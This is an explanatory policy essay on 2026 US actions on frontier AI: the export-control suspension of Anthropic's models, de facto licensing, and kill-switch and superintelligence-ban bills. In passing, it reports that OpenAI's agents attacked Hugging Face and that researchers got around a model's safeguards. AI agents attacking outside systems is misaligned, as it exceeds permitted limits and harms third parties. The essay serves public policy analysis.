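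Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The programme is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section establishing it authorises compulsory licensing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the framework should have been mandatory.

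On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The department relied on export controls. American law treats showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found this legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also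 find. The company wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after the Commerce Department relaxed its controls, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A week later the administration let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 widely.

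### Licensing without a licence

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He argues this at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, as a licensing agency would. No law obliged OpenAI to limit its release, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it is hard to refuse a request from a government that can shut down a company's best product the same evening.

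Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the limited release of GPT-5.6 as the sign that the government's intervention had become a policy for the whole industry. If the government had acted only against Anthropic, its action could be explained as a quarrel with one company.

But a drug company that wants a licence at least knows which trials to run, and can appeal if the FDA refuses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration itself, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but were still keeping it secret in October. Conner pointed out that a president could use such a system to give one party's campaign early access to the best models, or to hold back a competitor of a company his family had invested in.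 There is no evidence that Trump has done either, but outsiders would struggle to find out under secret rules.

The delays lasted less than three weeks for Anthropic and less than two for OpenAI, well under the 60 to 90 days of Amodei's proposed speed limit. But a company can't plan around a letter that arrives three days after the launch, as it could around a known delay.

### Reactions to the controls

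Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had already thrown Anthropic out of its building. Sacks, who had left the White House by then but was still attacking "doomerism", defended the controls, saying they were meant to keep a "cyber weapon" from people who shouldn't have it.

Safety advocates could hardly object to the principle. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which was sympathetic to AI safety, noted with some amusement that many of them had long wanted something like this. But it called the new system "the worst version" of licensing, because officials had acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, against a company they already disliked. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law.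 Supporting the power while objecting to this use of it is consistent, but also convenient, since any company whose model the government blocks will say that the evidence was thin.

Most libertarians defended a company they had spent years criticising. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, published in Reason, Brown (2026) suspected that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration had already responded to that refusal by designating the company a "supply chain risk", though a judge temporarily blocked the designation. Brown also asked why a model too dangerous for Britons was safe for Americans. According to Transformer, officials wanted to block access for everybody and knew that an order about foreigners would do it.

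Thierer told Brown's readers much the same. He thought Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", but he called the order "truly outrageous" and asked people to judge it on its merits. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes Dean Ball as baffled that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep American models from the British.

At the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) judged the order in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* by four ordinary legal principles: rules should be public, people should be able to know them before they act, officials need clear authority, and like cases should be treated alike. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, and nobody had expected it. Frazier doubted that export laws were meant for AI models, and he noted that other companies offering models with advanced hacking abilities had received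 no such letter.

Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argued that the episode was worse than the formal licensing it had warned against. It also predicted that Anthropic would eventually benefit. The government had shown that it could block a release, so once the export controls lapsed, the company could present proper licensing as the moderate alternative. The argument will quite likely go that way, but it seems unlikely that Anthropic planned the episode, because the company lost access to its best product for more than two weeks.

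These critics differ over the remedy. Frazier and *Out of Control* call on Congress to write clear rules for frontier models. Brown thinks it naive to expect neutral rules, because any president who can block a model will be tempted to favour friends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, has a similar fear about testing before release, since an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety. Brown's objection is harder for safety advocates to answer. Published standards and a right of appeal would make abuse more difficult, but the official applying the standards would still work for the president.

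### Do the warnings invite nationalisation?

In June 2026 Sacks argued that the AI laboratories' own warnings were inviting nationalisation. Atomic energy is a precedent. American leaders regarded it as too dangerous for private hands, and in 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on it. Companies could not own reactors until 1954. If executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, officials may well turn to similar laws.

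The events of that month give Sacks some support. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) quotes him reminding people that Anthropic itself had publicised how dangerous Mythos was. Fortune (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have avoided the crisis with a different political message. It also thought that Washington was now running something close to a licensing regime.

But the government had sources besides the company's warnings. Amazon reported the flaw in Fable's safeguards, and Britain's AI Security Institute had independently tested Mythos's hacking ability. If Anthropic had kept quiet, officials would have found out a little later, possibly from an attack. The government's hostility could also stem from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which began over the company's limits on military use, not its predictions of disaster. A better test will come when a company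 that plays down the danger, such as Meta, builds a model with similar abilities. If the government restricts that model too, the warnings probably mattered little.

The government also did not nationalise anything in June. It took no shares and appointed no managers, and both companies were selling their models again by mid-July. Sacks blamed the companies for inviting more federal control while he was defending the strongest federal control yet imposed on an AI company. He may still be right that frightening language makes a government takeover easier. That gives executives a reason to describe the danger accurately, but it doesn't justify hiding it if they believe it is real.

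### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

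Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that one trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but would not cover the June case, in which officials feared what users might do with Fable, though the bill includes other emergencies. Much of the bill's reach would depend on rules that have not yet been written, because the federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents count.

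According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without a kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to disobey for a while. Two safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill.

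Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the House progressives, would go much further with a bill that permanently bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get the department's approval before releasing a model publicly. The department would also work with the State Department towards an international ban. Companies that broke the prohibitions could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

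The worst flaw in Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is its definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches human performance AGI. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the best models of 2026, which solve open problems in mathematics and write most of their makers' code, already qualify. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but a developer facing prison would be more concerned with the definition.

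Safety advocates split over this bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously, but wanted "a more measured approach".

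Reason called both bills "absurd proposals". Libertarians have grounds to oppose each, but the first resembles a power to recall a faulty car, while the second resembles requiring permission to build any car and permanently banning the fastest ones. Neither has good prospects. Cappelletti thought the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it still had no number on 23 September. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, whereas the export law that Lutnick used in June has no such deadline.
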